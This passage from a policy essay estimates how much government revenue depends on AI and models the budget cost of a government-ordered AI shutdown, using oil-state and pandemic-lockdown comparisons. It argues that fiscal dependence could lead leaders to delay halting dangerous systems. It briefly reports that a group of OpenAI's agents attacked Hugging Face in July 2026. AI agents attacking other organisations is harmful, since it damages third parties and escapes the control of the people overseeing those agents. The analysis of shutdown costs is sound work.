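In November 2001, more than four months into the fiscal year, the LAO expected income tax revenue to fall from $44.8 billion to $36.7 billion, but it fell to about $33 billion. Lost revenue from capital gains and stock options accounts for nearly all of the decline, so revenue from the tax on ordinary wages must have been fairly stable.

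The crash left California spending over $10 billion a year more than it collected in revenue. Voters recalled Governor Gray Davis in October 2003, though they were also angry about electricity shortages. In March 2004 they approved $15 billion of borrowing to cover past deficits.

The dot-com crash shows how quickly revenue from taxes linked to share prices can vanish, but the internet itself kept running, so companies that used it could go on earning and paying tax. Companies also now pay more staff in shares than in options. Employees owe tax on the full value of their shares on the day they vest, so halving the share price halves their taxable pay, whereas with options the same fall could cut taxable pay by three-quarters. Capital gains, however, are as sensitive to share prices as they were in 2000.

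### Chip exporters, Washington and the Gulf

South Korea and Taiwan make many of the chips that AI systems run on, so they collect more of their AI revenue from company profits. This revenue can be unstable. South Korea's corporate tax revenue fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024, a drop equal to about a tenth of all national tax revenue in 2022. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the country's two largest chipmakers, lost so much money in the 2023 memory-chip slump that they owed no corporate tax for that year. Other companies' profits also fell, so chips explain only part of the drop.

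AI then revived the industry. SK Hynix, which supplies the fast memory that AI chips need, made an operating profit of about 47 trillion won in 2025. At South Korea's top national corporate tax rate of 24%, it would owe about 11 trillion won before credits, or roughly 3% of that year's national tax revenue. Companies pay much of this tax the year after they earn the profit, so revenue from the boom may continue briefly after profits fall.

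Taiwan depends heavily on one company, TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC's income tax for 2024 was about NT$230 billion, equal to 6% of Taiwan's tax revenue, though it owed a little of this abroad. The company attributed about 15% of its sales that year to AI processors. If AI accounted for the same share of its tax, that share was about NT$35 billion, or 1% of Taiwan's tax revenue. AI's share of TSMC's sales has since grown. The government also receives dividends, because a state fund owns about 6% of the company.

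Taxes on AI companies' profits are still a minor source of revenue for the US federal government. The Congressional Budget Office put total federal revenue at $5.2 trillion in the year to September 2025, including $452 billion of corporate income tax. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reported a worldwide income tax expense of about $11 billion for the year to January 2025, which would be 0.2% of federal revenue even if all of it went to the federal government. Nvidia has grown very fast since then, but five times as much tax would still be about 1% of federal revenue.

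The federal government probably collects more from shareholders. Californians' capital gains rose by $156 billion between 2023 and 2025. Taxing that increase at the top federal rate of 23.8% would bring in about $37 billion, or 0.7% of federal revenue. Some of those gains had nothing to do with AI, but the estimate also leaves out Americans in other states who own AI shares.

The federal government also takes a share of the revenue from some chip sales to China. It agreed with Nvidia and AMD in August 2025 to take 15%, and later announced a 25% share for a more powerful Nvidia chip. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the government imposed the 25% charge as a tariff on chips that enter the United States before going abroad. If companies sold $10 billion of these chips to China in a year, the government would receive $2.5 billion, less than 0.05% of its revenue.

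The United Arab Emirates has invested heavily in AI, but it has little AI revenue to lose yet. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, owns stakes in leading AI developers, and a large data centre campus is under construction in the emirate. The country has no personal income tax and normally taxes company profits at 9%. Its shares in AI companies are part of its savings, and they produce revenue only when the companies pay dividends or the state sells at a profit. A fall in AI share prices would therefore reduce those savings first.

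The table collects these amounts. All of them are estimates, and each covers only part of a government's AI-derived revenue.

| Government | Source of revenue | Amount a year | Share of revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Income tax linked to AI share prices | $11–25 billion | 4–10% of the General Fund | 2025–26 |
| South Korea | Corporate tax on SK Hynix, before credits | About 11 trillion won | About 3% of national tax | 2025 profits |
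| Taiwan | TSMC's tax on AI processors | About NT$35 billion | About 1% of all tax | 2024 |
| United States | Californians' extra capital gains, all shares and assets | About $37 billion | 0.7% of federal revenue | 2025 compared with 2023 |
| United Arab Emirates | Dividends and profits from AI stakes | Probably very small | Probably well below 1% | 2025 |

None of these governments is close to depending on AI the way a rentier state depends on resource rents. Even California's estimated share of revenue from AI is below the 16% that Norway got from oil in the mid-1980s, though California has much smaller savings for its size than Norway has today.

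### If AI raises output

The federal figure could be larger if it included tax on the extra output AI generates in other industries. *How will AI impact the federal budget*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, cites estimates that AI could make the American economy about 1.9% larger by 2035. If revenue grows in proportion, about 2% of federal revenue would depend on that extra output. The memo forecasts that the annual deficit will shrink by only 0.3% of GDP.

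The Budget Lab at Yale University estimates a larger improvement of 1.6% of GDP in favourable conditions. Its estimate falls to 0.8% when it includes labour market disruption and spending on displaced workers.

Revenue may grow more slowly than output because AI could move income from workers to company owners. The top federal rate is 37% on wages but 21% on company profits, as Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) notes in its account of the Yale work. However, profits paid out as dividends are taxed again. A company that earns $100 pays $21 in tax, and a wealthy shareholder who receives the other $79 as a dividend can owe another $19, for a total of about $40. The government loses revenue mainly when companies keep their profits, investors hold on to their shares, or the owner is a pension account or charity that pays no tax.

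### If AI replaces most workers

Government revenue would depend much more on AI only if the economy changed much more. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, starts from the claim that 84% of federal revenue comes from labour. Individual income tax and payroll tax together supplied almost exactly that share in 2024. If RAND added the two, its figure includes tax on capital gains and dividends, so the true share from labour is somewhat lower.

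In RAND's scenarios, the effect on revenue depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and on how companies price AI. Suppose an AI system that costs $10,000 a year to run replaces a worker who earned $100,000. If one company controls the technology and charges $90,000, it makes a profit of $80,000 and owes $16,800 in federal tax. If competition forces the price down to $10,000, the AI company makes no profit to tax. The employer saves $90,000, which it may keep as taxable profit or pass on to its customers as lower prices.

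A government would therefore come to depend on AI companies' profits only if those companies could keep charging well above cost. If they couldn't, widespread price cuts could cause deflation, RAND warns, and the government would have to repay its existing debt in dollars that were worth more.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, look further ahead and ask which taxes would remain effective if machines could do virtually all economically valuable work. They divide the change into two stages. In the first, AI displaces human labour, and taxes on what people buy may become a primary source of revenue. Economists usually advise taxing most goods at the same rate and redistributing money through the income tax. The case for that approach is much weaker if few people earn wages, and charging different rates on different goods becomes more useful.

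A government could depend on AI for revenue even if it had no tax specifically on AI. If AI systems produced most goods and services, revenue from a sales tax on food and clothing would depend on them too, because there would be much less to sell if the systems stopped.

In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources to build more of themselves. People then consume too small a share of output for a tax on human consumption to raise enough revenue. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a resource that grows back, because taking more now leaves less to take later.

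Suppose AI systems worth $100 billion grow in value by 10% a year. A government that takes 8% of their value each year collects $8 billion at first, but leaves them growing by only 2%. A government that takes 4% starts with $4 billion, but its yearly revenue overtakes the first government's after about 18 years. The best tax rate depends on how much people value income now over income later.

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a summary of this work, also distinguishes AI services that people buy for themselves from AI used to produce other things. A tax on a household's AI subscription resembles an ordinary sales tax, but a tax on the computing power a factory uses raises the cost of production and discourages investment. Korinek serves unpaid on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the research.

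These results are about what governments should tax under extreme assumptions, and they don't predict what governments will collect. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), a working paper on several long-term scenarios for the United States, calls the nature, timing and size of AI's economic effects highly uncertain.

### Could states come to live on AI rents?

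In The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare advanced AI to oil because it needs enormous capital and a few companies and states are likely to control it. They argue that if AI replaces workers, governments will collect less from wages and more from AI companies. Governments will then have less reason to pay for schools and other services that make people productive, much as some oil states have neglected citizens whose taxes they don't need.

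Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. By comparison, Drago and Laine put resource income at about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The corporate figure covers all companies, so the share from AI is far smaller.

Corporate taxes would have to grow almost eightfold to supply half of an average OECD government's revenue if its other revenue stayed the same, or almost fourfold if its other revenue fell by half. Mass job losses would reduce that other revenue, so much smaller AI profits could make governments this dependent on corporate taxes.

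The forecast depends on three things happening together. AI and robots have to replace most workers, including manual ones, without creating enough new work to make up for the lost jobs. AI companies have to keep earning rents, though competition could push their prices towards cost, as in one of RAND's cases. Governments also have to be able to tax those rents. The United States could tax AI companies based there, but a country that only buys their services might lose its wage tax revenue and gain little in return.

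Governments that depend on oil rents can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine note that Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. They expect AI to make governments less likely to treat their people well, because a government with automated surveillance and weapons would have less to fear from a revolt. Their argument is about political power, so it could be right even if AI taxes never supplied most of a government's revenue.

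## What a sudden AI shutdown would do to a budget

An AI shutdown is a government order to stop running most advanced AI systems, not only to stop training new ones. No government has ordered one, so any estimate of the budget loss has to start from assumptions instead of measured outcomes like those from the oil cases. Simple arithmetic can still show roughly how large the loss would be and what it would depend on.

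### A formula for the lost revenue

A shutdown would remove a government's AI-derived revenue and cause a second-round loss as the rest of the economy shrank. The total depends on three numbers:

- *r* is government revenue before the shutdown, as a share of GDP.
- *s* is the share of that revenue derived from AI.
- *y* is the fall in GDP.

If all other revenue falls in line with GDP, then

*revenue lost in a year, as a share of GDP before the shutdown = r × [s + (1 − s) × y]*

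Suppose a country has a GDP of $1,000 billion and its government collects $300 billion, so r is 30%. If a fifth of that revenue comes from AI, the shutdown removes $60 billion directly. If GDP also falls by 8%, the other $240 billion in revenue shrinks by about $19 billion. The government loses about $79 billion in total, or 7.9% of the country's earlier GDP.

This example is the middle case in the table, between a government that depends much less on AI and one that depends much more on it. All the inputs are assumptions, and r is 30% in every case.

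| Case | Revenue derived from AI (s) | Fall in GDP (y) | Revenue lost, share of earlier GDP | Revenue lost, share of all revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 2% | 2.1% | 7% |
| Middle | 20% | 8% | 7.9% | 26% |
| High | 50% | 30% | 19.5% | 65% |

American federal, state and local governments together collect roughly 30% of GDP. Britain collects more in tax, 36% of GDP in 2025–26, according to LBC's *Budget 2026 forecasts* (2026). With r at 36%, each loss would be a fifth larger.

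The low case is closest to the present. Its 5% is near the bottom of the range estimated for California, but above the partial estimates of about 3% for South Korea and 1% for Taiwan and the United States. If s is 1% and GDP still falls by 2%, the loss is 0.9% of GDP.

Britain has few large AI companies, but it also collects more tax when share prices rise. In March 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, raised its forecast of tax revenue, and about two-thirds of the increase came from higher share prices, according to Why Media's *OBR forecasts record high tax burden* (2026). AI was only one reason those prices rose.

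The other two cases describe economies that don't exist yet. An 8% fall in GDP would be a little smaller than Britain's in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. A 30% fall would match the drop in Venezuela's output per person between 2013 and 2016, but in one year instead of three.

### Which assumption matters most

In the middle case, the result is most sensitive to AI's share of revenue, s. Changing only s to 5% or 50% gives a loss of 3.8% or 16.2% of GDP. Changing only the fall in GDP to 2% or 30% gives a loss of 6.5% or 13.2%, and changing only r to 20% or 40% gives 5.3% or 10.6%.

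For a government today, the fall in GDP matters at least as much. If GDP fell by 8% in the low case, the revenue loss would rise from 2.1% to 3.8%, even though AI supplied only 5% of revenue. A finance ministry that counted only the taxes AI companies pay could miss most of the revenue it would lose.

The formula may overstate the loss in the high case because it partly counts the AI industry twice. The fall in GDP includes AI companies' lost output, and their taxes are already counted in s. If they produced 20% of GDP, the rest of the economy would have to shrink by only 12.5% for GDP to fall by 30%. The revenue loss would then be 16.9% of GDP instead of 19.5%.

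The effect on the budget also depends on whose income falls. In Britain, the effective tax rate is about 40% on income from work, 17% on company profits and 10% on consumer spending, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025). A £10 billion fall in wages would cost the government about £4 billion, while the same fall in profits would cost £1.7 billion. A halt to data centre construction could slightly raise corporate tax revenue for a while, because profitable companies would have less investment to deduct.

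### From lost revenue to a deficit

A revenue loss and a deficit are different quantities. The deficit also depends on the government's position before the shock and on how it responds:

*new deficit = old deficit + revenue lost + extra spending − spending cuts and new taxes*

Saudi Arabia lost revenue equal to about 18% of GDP in 2015, but its deficit was only 15% of GDP because the government cut spending by more than its initial deficit.

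After an AI shutdown, the government would also have to support people who lost their jobs. Suppose supporting each of them costs 20% of an average worker's output. The yearly cost would then be 0.2% of pre-shutdown GDP if 1% of workers lost their jobs (the low case), 1% if 5% did (the middle case) and 3% if 15% did (the high case).

Unemployment is especially hard to predict because a shutdown would also create work. Companies that had replaced their accountants with AI would need accountants again. But finding and training them would take time, and some companies would fail before then.

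Bank rescues could cost much more. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), the Bank's staff modelled a crash in AI share prices that lowers British GDP by 2.2 points, and judged that British banks could withstand an economic shock of that size. The low case therefore includes no rescue. The middle and high cases assume rescues costing 2% and 5% of GDP. These are guesses and could easily be too low, since Ireland spent about 40% of a year's GDP on its banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments sometimes recover part of the money by selling their stakes in the banks.

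With this extra spending, the shutdown would add 2.3% of pre-shutdown GDP to the deficit in the low case, 10.9% in the middle case and 27.5% in the high case. Most governments would already be running a deficit. Britain's was expected to be 4.2% of GDP in 2026–27, according to LBC's *Inflation to surge beyond forecasts as UK economy set for growth slowdown* (2026).

The next table starts from an assumed deficit of 4%. It shows each deficit as a share of post-shutdown GDP so that the results are comparable with the oil cases.

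| Case | Deficit, share of that year's GDP | What the government had done |
|---|---|---|
| AI shutdown, low case | 6% | Nothing yet |
| Soviet Union, 1987 | 7% | Raised spending |
| Saudi Arabia, 2015 | 15% | Cut spending by 12% |
| AI shutdown, middle case | 16% | Nothing yet |
| Venezuela, 2018 | About 30% | Stopped most debt payments |
| AI shutdown, high case | 45% | Nothing yet |

Rich countries could probably finance the low case, but it would still be a serious setback for Britain. Borrowing there is due to fall to around 2% of GDP in the medium term (Hall-Strutt, 2026, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*), and the loss would roughly double that.

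The middle case is close to the deficits of about 15% of GDP that Britain and the United States ran during the pandemic. Both governments were able to borrow that much, but their central banks were buying large amounts of government bonds. In the high case, a government would probably have to cut spending drastically or print money to cover the deficit, which led to hyperinflation in Venezuela.

### Official scenarios for an AI crash

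The Bank of England is one of several official bodies that have estimated what a fall in AI share prices would do. In its scenario, investors lose confidence in AI's productivity and profits. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points. The Bank attributes about half of the fall in British GDP to these higher borrowing costs and 36% to share prices. It gives no figure for tax revenue, but if revenue fell in proportion to GDP, the loss would be about 0.8% of GDP at Britain's tax take.

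Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) modelled a 35% fall in British and world share prices in 2026–27. The scenario isn't specific to AI, but the OBR noted that American shares were about as expensive relative to profits as in the dot-com boom. In this scenario, British GDP is 0.6% lower at the worst point and 0.1% lower in the medium term. The government's current budget, which excludes investment, is £16 billion (0.4% of GDP) worse by 2029–30, or £9 billion worse if British shares fall by only 15%.

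The two estimates for GDP are closer than they look. Share prices account for about 0.8 points of the Bank's 2.2, or about 0.6 if they fall by 35% instead of 45%. Much of the remaining difference comes from company borrowing costs, which a shutdown would probably raise because AI companies have so much new debt.

The OBR's result also suggests that revenue can fall by much more than GDP. If tax had fallen in proportion to the 0.1% drop in GDP, the loss would be about 0.04% of GDP, a tenth of the damage to the budget. Higher debt interest may explain part of the gap, but lower share prices also reduce revenue from taxes on capital gains, dividends and inheritances, even when most people keep their jobs. The formula therefore probably understates the loss of other revenue in a shutdown that causes a crash.

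A £16 billion loss would also break the British government's budget rule. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, left himself a margin of £15 billion in 2029–30, down from £26 billion in the previous forecast.

In *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) modelled a milder case, in which a moderate drop in AI share prices and tighter credit reduce global growth by 0.4%. American shares were worth 226% of a year's output, compared with 132% in 2001, so even a modest fall could noticeably reduce household spending. A 45% fall would wipe out share wealth worth about a year's output.

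The IMF also warned in its April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* that prices could fall even if AI does raise productivity, because competition could stop companies from charging much more than their costs.

All these scenarios differ from a shutdown because the AI systems keep running while investors lose money. A law firm could still use AI to read contracts, perhaps at a lower price, and a new owner could take over a bankrupt data centre and sell its computing power cheaply. In a shutdown, the law firm would lose the service, and the data centre could earn money only from work the shutdown order still allowed.

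A shutdown could also cause a larger fall in share prices. By June 2026, AI companies made up about half of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If those companies lost 70% of their value and the others lost 20%, the index would fall by 45%, as in the Bank's scenario. A 70% fall is far from certain because many of the AI companies have other large businesses, but some that sell little except AI could lose nearly all their value.

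### The cost of losing the systems themselves

A rough estimate of the cost of halting AI is the amount it adds to the economy. In January 2026 the IMF thought AI could raise global activity by 0.3% that year if the promised productivity gains materialized. Third Way cites a forecast that AI will make the American economy 1.9% larger by 2035, which implies that a later halt would cost more.

The Office for Budget Responsibility estimated that if productivity growth rose to 1.5% a year, partly because of AI, the British government's current budget surplus in 2029–30 would be £59 billion instead of £22 billion. A government that had already committed the extra £37 billion, about 1% of GDP, would have to find that money elsewhere if it halted AI.

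These figures measure the growth a country would give up, and a sudden stop could cost more than that. Companies that have reorganised their work around AI can't return to their old methods quickly, because they may have dismissed the staff and scrapped the software they used before.

A temporary loss of the internet is closer to this kind of disruption. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated in 2016 that it would cost a highly connected country $23.6 million per day for every 10 million people, or about 2% of daily output if GDP per person is $45,000. This gives some support for the 2% in the low case, though many people use the internet for things that don't require advanced AI. The estimate can't be used to predict losses in an economy where AI does most of the work.

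### Why the oil arithmetic changes

In the earlier example, roughly halving the oil price removed 59% of the rent, but a complete AI shutdown would remove all AI revenue. If AI revenue fell by only 59% in the middle case, the government would lose 5.5% of GDP instead of 7.9%.

Cheap oil also leaves importers with more money to spend on other things, while a shutdown would leave AI's customers without a service they had chosen to buy. This difference may be smaller in practice. Kabundi and Ohnsorge found no meaningful output gains in energy-importing emerging and developing economies after supply-driven oil price falls. They cite research suggesting that the losses come earlier than the gains, and that uncertainty hurts exporters more than cheap oil helps importers. Still, an importing government pays less for fuel when oil prices fall, and a shutdown would bring no equivalent saving.

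The number of governments borrowing at once would matter much more. Saudi Arabia's 2015 deficit was slightly more than 0.1% of world output, so the rest of the world could easily lend it the money. If countries producing half of world output faced the middle case together, they would need to borrow about an extra 5% of world output in a single year.

Governments might already face high borrowing costs when a shutdown came. Government bond yields have reached their highest levels in nearly two decades in several rich countries, according to the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The July edition noted that investors expect AI-driven growth to help governments manage their debts. A shutdown would end that expectation, so lenders might charge more. The OBR estimated that interest rates one percentage point higher would cost Britain £16 billion in 2029–30,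 as much as its share-price crash scenario.

Interest rates could fall instead. Frightened investors often sell shares to buy government bonds, and central banks usually cut rates in a recession. AI companies would also stop competing with governments for loans. The largest technology companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026). Governments with low inflation and trusted currencies would probably benefit most, while heavily indebted ones might still have to pay more to borrow.

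The same company debt could turn a shutdown into a banking problem. Lenders to a data centre expect to be repaid from its earnings. If it earns nothing, they can seize only buildings and chips that few people would want. The Bank of England warned that such chips have short and uncertain lives, so a long shutdown could leave them outdated before they ran again. A growing share of the money comes from private lenders outside the banking system, which makes it harder to know who would bear the losses.

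Share prices would fall before tax receipts did, and perhaps before the government ordered a shutdown, because investors would sell as soon as they thought one was likely. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported that worries about AI companies' prospects had already pushed major share indices down by 4% to 6% over three months by late November 2026.

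Tax revenue might rise briefly before it dropped if investors sold early, as many did in California in 2000. A finance ministry would therefore have some warning, but receipts in the first months would understate the problem. Companies can also use losses from one year to reduce their tax in later years, so some revenue would stay low after the AI systems restarted.

### What would soften the loss

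A government that borrows in its own currency would be safer than Mexico or Nigeria was in 1986. The United States can't run out of dollars to repay its bonds, and its central bank can buy them if private investors hesitate. But new money can't replace the work that AI systems had been doing. If output fell by 30% while the government kept paying everyone as before, people would have the same money to spend on far fewer goods, so prices would rise. Central bank support would therefore be much less risky in the low case than in the high one.

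A partial stop could save more revenue than a gradual one. If the order in the middle case covered only the most capable systems, so that the government kept half of its AI-derived revenue, the revenue loss would drop from 7.9% of GDP to 4.9%, even if GDP still fell by 8%. If the government instead stopped every system but gave companies enough notice to halve the fall in GDP, it would eventually lose 7% of GDP a year. The notice would still help, because the loss would build up over several years and the government could raise other taxes in the meantime.

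A credible restart date would protect share prices and the taxes that depend on them. A share's price reflects all the profits investors expect, with later profits counting for less. If investors discount future profits by 8% a year and expect steady earnings, losing one year's profits lowers the price by about 7%. Losing five years' profits lowers it by about 32%, and a permanent stop removes the whole value of the stopped business. Losses would be larger for companies with heavy debts, because they would still owe interest during the stop.

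Investors would have to believe any restart date the government announced. Saudi Arabia could decide when to pump more oil, but a government that stopped AI systems because they were dangerous could not know when they would be safe to restart. It could publish the tests a system would have to pass, which would give companies a target, but investors would still have to guess how long passing them would take.

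## Why a government might refuse to shut AI down

If AI supplied a large part of public revenue, a government might keep dangerous systems running because it was afraid of the budget crisis that would follow a shutdown. The argument has five steps:

1. The government's budget depends on AI.
2. A shutdown would cause a large, certain and immediate loss.
3. Leaders expect the public to blame them for that loss.
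4. The danger is uncertain, and if the shutdown works, nobody ever sees the catastrophe it prevented.
5. Leaders therefore put off the decision.

The best-known source for the fiscal part of the argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025). Like Drago and Laine, Kulveit and colleagues expect states to rely less on their citizens' taxes and more on AI profits, and they worry that citizens would then lose influence over their governments. The further step in the refusal argument is that a government that depends on AI profits has a reason to keep the systems running.

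*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a similar case. It proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The paper overstates the parallel with oil when it claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

A token tax could also make a shutdown harder, because any pensions a government paid out of it would depend on companies continuing to process tokens. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* describes a related conflict: a tax on AI can raise a lot of money only if it doesn't slow AI down much.

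### Objections to each step

No large government depends on AI for revenue yet. AI supplies an estimated 4% to 10% of California's main budget and probably much less of most national ones. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) disputes that this will change much, because workers who lose their jobs to AI are unlikely to leave the labour market for good. That forecast is reasonable for the next few years, but it would be wrong if AI could also do the jobs those workers moved to.

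Tax systems also limit how much a government depends on AI revenue. John Iselin of the Yale team told Axios that unless the United States changes how it taxes capital income, it will leave a lot of revenue from AI growth uncollected.

A finance ministry might even gain from slowing AI, because most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues discuss this gap in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. At British tax rates, the government loses about £2.3 billion for every £10 billion that moves from wages to profits.

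But a government can depend on money it has not received yet. Ieong and colleagues find that many governments' AI strategies assume that productivity growth will bring in revenue to help pay for ageing populations and public services. Fortune (2026) reported that Moody's, the credit rating agency, warned against treating AI as an "immediate fiscal windfall". A government that had already promised the windfall to pensioners would find it harder to order a shutdown, even if AI had raised little revenue so far.

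The loss from a shutdown is less certain than the argument assumes. It could be anywhere from about 2% of GDP to almost 20%, depending on how much the economy relied on AI, and it might look small at first. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had added only about 0.3% to American GDP, because most of the investment goes on imports, and that the stock market boom brought the total to about 0.6%.

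Furman expects roughly the same amount to disappear, but faster, if construction and the share gains end. His simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI, so a shutdown would cause a larger loss than he estimates.

Part of the loss from a shutdown would show up in share prices almost at once. Shares slipped on 14 September 2026, two days after the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026). Two days after the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5% in a day and the chipmaker AMD fell 17.3%. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) linked the falls to fears of tighter rules on data centres. If investors sell this heavily because new rules are possible, a leader could expect a much larger fall after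 ordering a shutdown.

However, voters might not blame a leader for shutting AI down. NDTV cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans thought technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society, and majorities in both parties wanted stricter regulation. In 2026, voters favoured tighter limits in at least 46 of about 50 local ballots on data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Hassett Says Trump Respects Communities Opposing Data Center Projects* (2026). But this support might not last through a real shutdown, because it is easier to vote against a building next door than to give up a service you use at work.

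The danger is sometimes visible, and a leader can point to a smaller disaster as some evidence that a larger one is possible. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited that attack in his call for a slowdown.

If a government expects to need a shutdown eventually, it will lose less by ordering one before its budget comes to depend on AI. But today's leader would take the blame for an early shutdown, while a successor would get most of the benefit.

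### What a leader risks and what the public risks

Suppose a leader has a 20% chance of losing office if AI keeps running and nothing goes wrong. A shutdown would raise that chance to 60% but remove the danger. Without one, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe during the leader's term, and a catastrophe would certainly end the leader's career. Then

*chance of losing office without a shutdown = p + (1 − p) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8p*

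A leader who cares only about staying in office compares this with 0.6 and orders the shutdown only if *p* is above 50%. More generally,

*threshold = (b − a) ÷ (1 − a)*

where *a* is the chance of losing office if nothing happens and *b* is the chance after a shutdown.

The public has more to lose from a catastrophe than from a change of leader. Take a country of 20 million people with a GDP of $1,000 billion, where a one-year shutdown would cost 8% of GDP, or $80 billion. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 1% of the population, or 200,000 people, and the public values preventing each death at $5 million. Rich countries often use values of several million dollars when setting safety rules. The deaths then count as a loss of $1,000 billion, so the shutdown is worthwhile if *p* is above 8%. If the catastrophe would kill 10%, the threshold is 0.8%.

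If *p* were 20%, this public would want the shutdown and the leader would refuse it. The public and the leader differ less when the shutdown has to last longer. If it lasted five years at the same annual cost, the public's threshold would rise to 40% for a catastrophe that kills 1% of people, but only to 4% for one that kills 10%.

The table shows how the leader's threshold changes in different circumstances. All the percentages are invented.

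| Situation | Chance of losing office with no shutdown or catastrophe | Chance after a shutdown | Leader acts if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| A buffer replaces the lost revenue for a year | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| The opposition supports the shutdown and shares the blame | 20% | 30% | 12.5% |
| A phased stop removes three-quarters of the danger | 20% | 40% | 31% |
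| The leader is already unpopular | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| The leader thinks a catastrophe is five times as bad as losing office | 20% | 60% | 8% |

Without such a buffer, the United States would have to borrow most of the money, and its politicians would have to agree to spend it. In November 2026 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that if an AI bust came within two years, the White House and Congress would not agree on any support for the economy, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Furman was less sure and recalled how aggressively President Donald Trump had responded to the pandemic. A leader who expected no such support would have more reason to fear a shutdown.

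A phased stop gives companies and workers time to adjust, so fewer of them turn against the leader. Its threshold is higher than the buffer's because some of the danger remains. *Data Center Moratoria Have A Lot To Recommend Them*, published in the economist Jared Bernstein's newsletter, supports the milder step of pausing data centre construction for less than a year, perhaps six months. Existing AI systems and the taxes on them would continue during the pause. This would harm a leader much less than a shutdown, but it would do nothing about systems that were already dangerous.

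The most important objection to the calculation is in the last row of the table. Leaders and their families live in the same world as everyone else, so most leaders would surely consider mass death much worse than losing an election. The model is therefore better at explaining why a leader might ignore a moderate danger, or one likely to arrive later. If a danger is spread evenly over twelve years and a leader has three years left in office, only about a quarter of it falls within the term.

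The 60% is also a guess. Most oil exporters that had unrest in the 1980s kept their system of government, although individual leaders were easier to replace.

### The pandemic closures

In the spring of 2020 most governments closed businesses and restricted travel to slow the spread of Covid-19. They knew this would reduce their revenue just as millions of people needed support. British output fell by about a fifth in April. The British government spent about £70 billion on the wages of workers who had been sent home, and its tax receipts for the year fell by about 8%.

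Governments with much less room to borrow did the same. India ordered 1.4 billion people to stay at home with four hours' notice, and its output from April to June was about 24% lower than a year earlier. In April its main sales tax brought in less than a third of what it had the year before, partly because the government had postponed filing deadlines.

Macau, a Chinese city, is the closest example of a rentier state shutting down its own source of rents. Casino taxes supplied about four-fifths of the government's revenue. In February 2020, when the city had only about ten confirmed COVID-19 cases, its chief executive closed every casino for fifteen days. Travel restrictions then kept most gamblers away, and casino revenue for the year fell by nearly 80%. The government had saved enough to cover several years of spending, and the chief executive did not have to face a popular election.

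Many elected leaders gained support after imposing Covid restrictions. In October 2020, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern's party won New Zealand's first single-party majority since the country adopted proportional voting. In March 2021, Mark McGowan's party won 53 of the 59 seats in Western Australia's lower house after he had closed the state's borders. Voters will forgive an order that causes them hardship, at least for a while, if they believe it protected them.

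The pandemic shows that fear of losing revenue, even a lot of it, does not always stop a government from acting. But a self-interested leader would also have ordered many of the closures. By late March 2020 the danger was certain, and people had seen it in television footage from hospitals in northern Italy. Dozens of governments acted within weeks of each other, so no leader stood out. Rich countries could borrow cheaply, and most leaders expected the closures to last only weeks. A leader considering an AI shutdown might have none of these advantages.

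The total revenue loss was also smaller than seemed likely in March 2020. US federal revenue fell by only about 1% in the year to September, because share prices soon recovered and government support kept up incomes and spending. Such support would do less to protect revenue after an AI shutdown.

Governments still hesitated over the closures. Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic concluded in 2025 that a lockdown one week earlier could have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Ministers delayed mostly because they were short of reliable data and doubted that people would obey for long, not because they feared losing revenue. But the case shows how much harm a short delay can do when a danger grows quickly.

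Governments find long revenue losses harder to accept than short ones. Soviet leaders were considering easing their anti-alcohol campaign within three years, and Saudi Arabia tolerated falling oil sales for only about four years before it raised output in 1985.

### A gas field the Dutch government was slow to close

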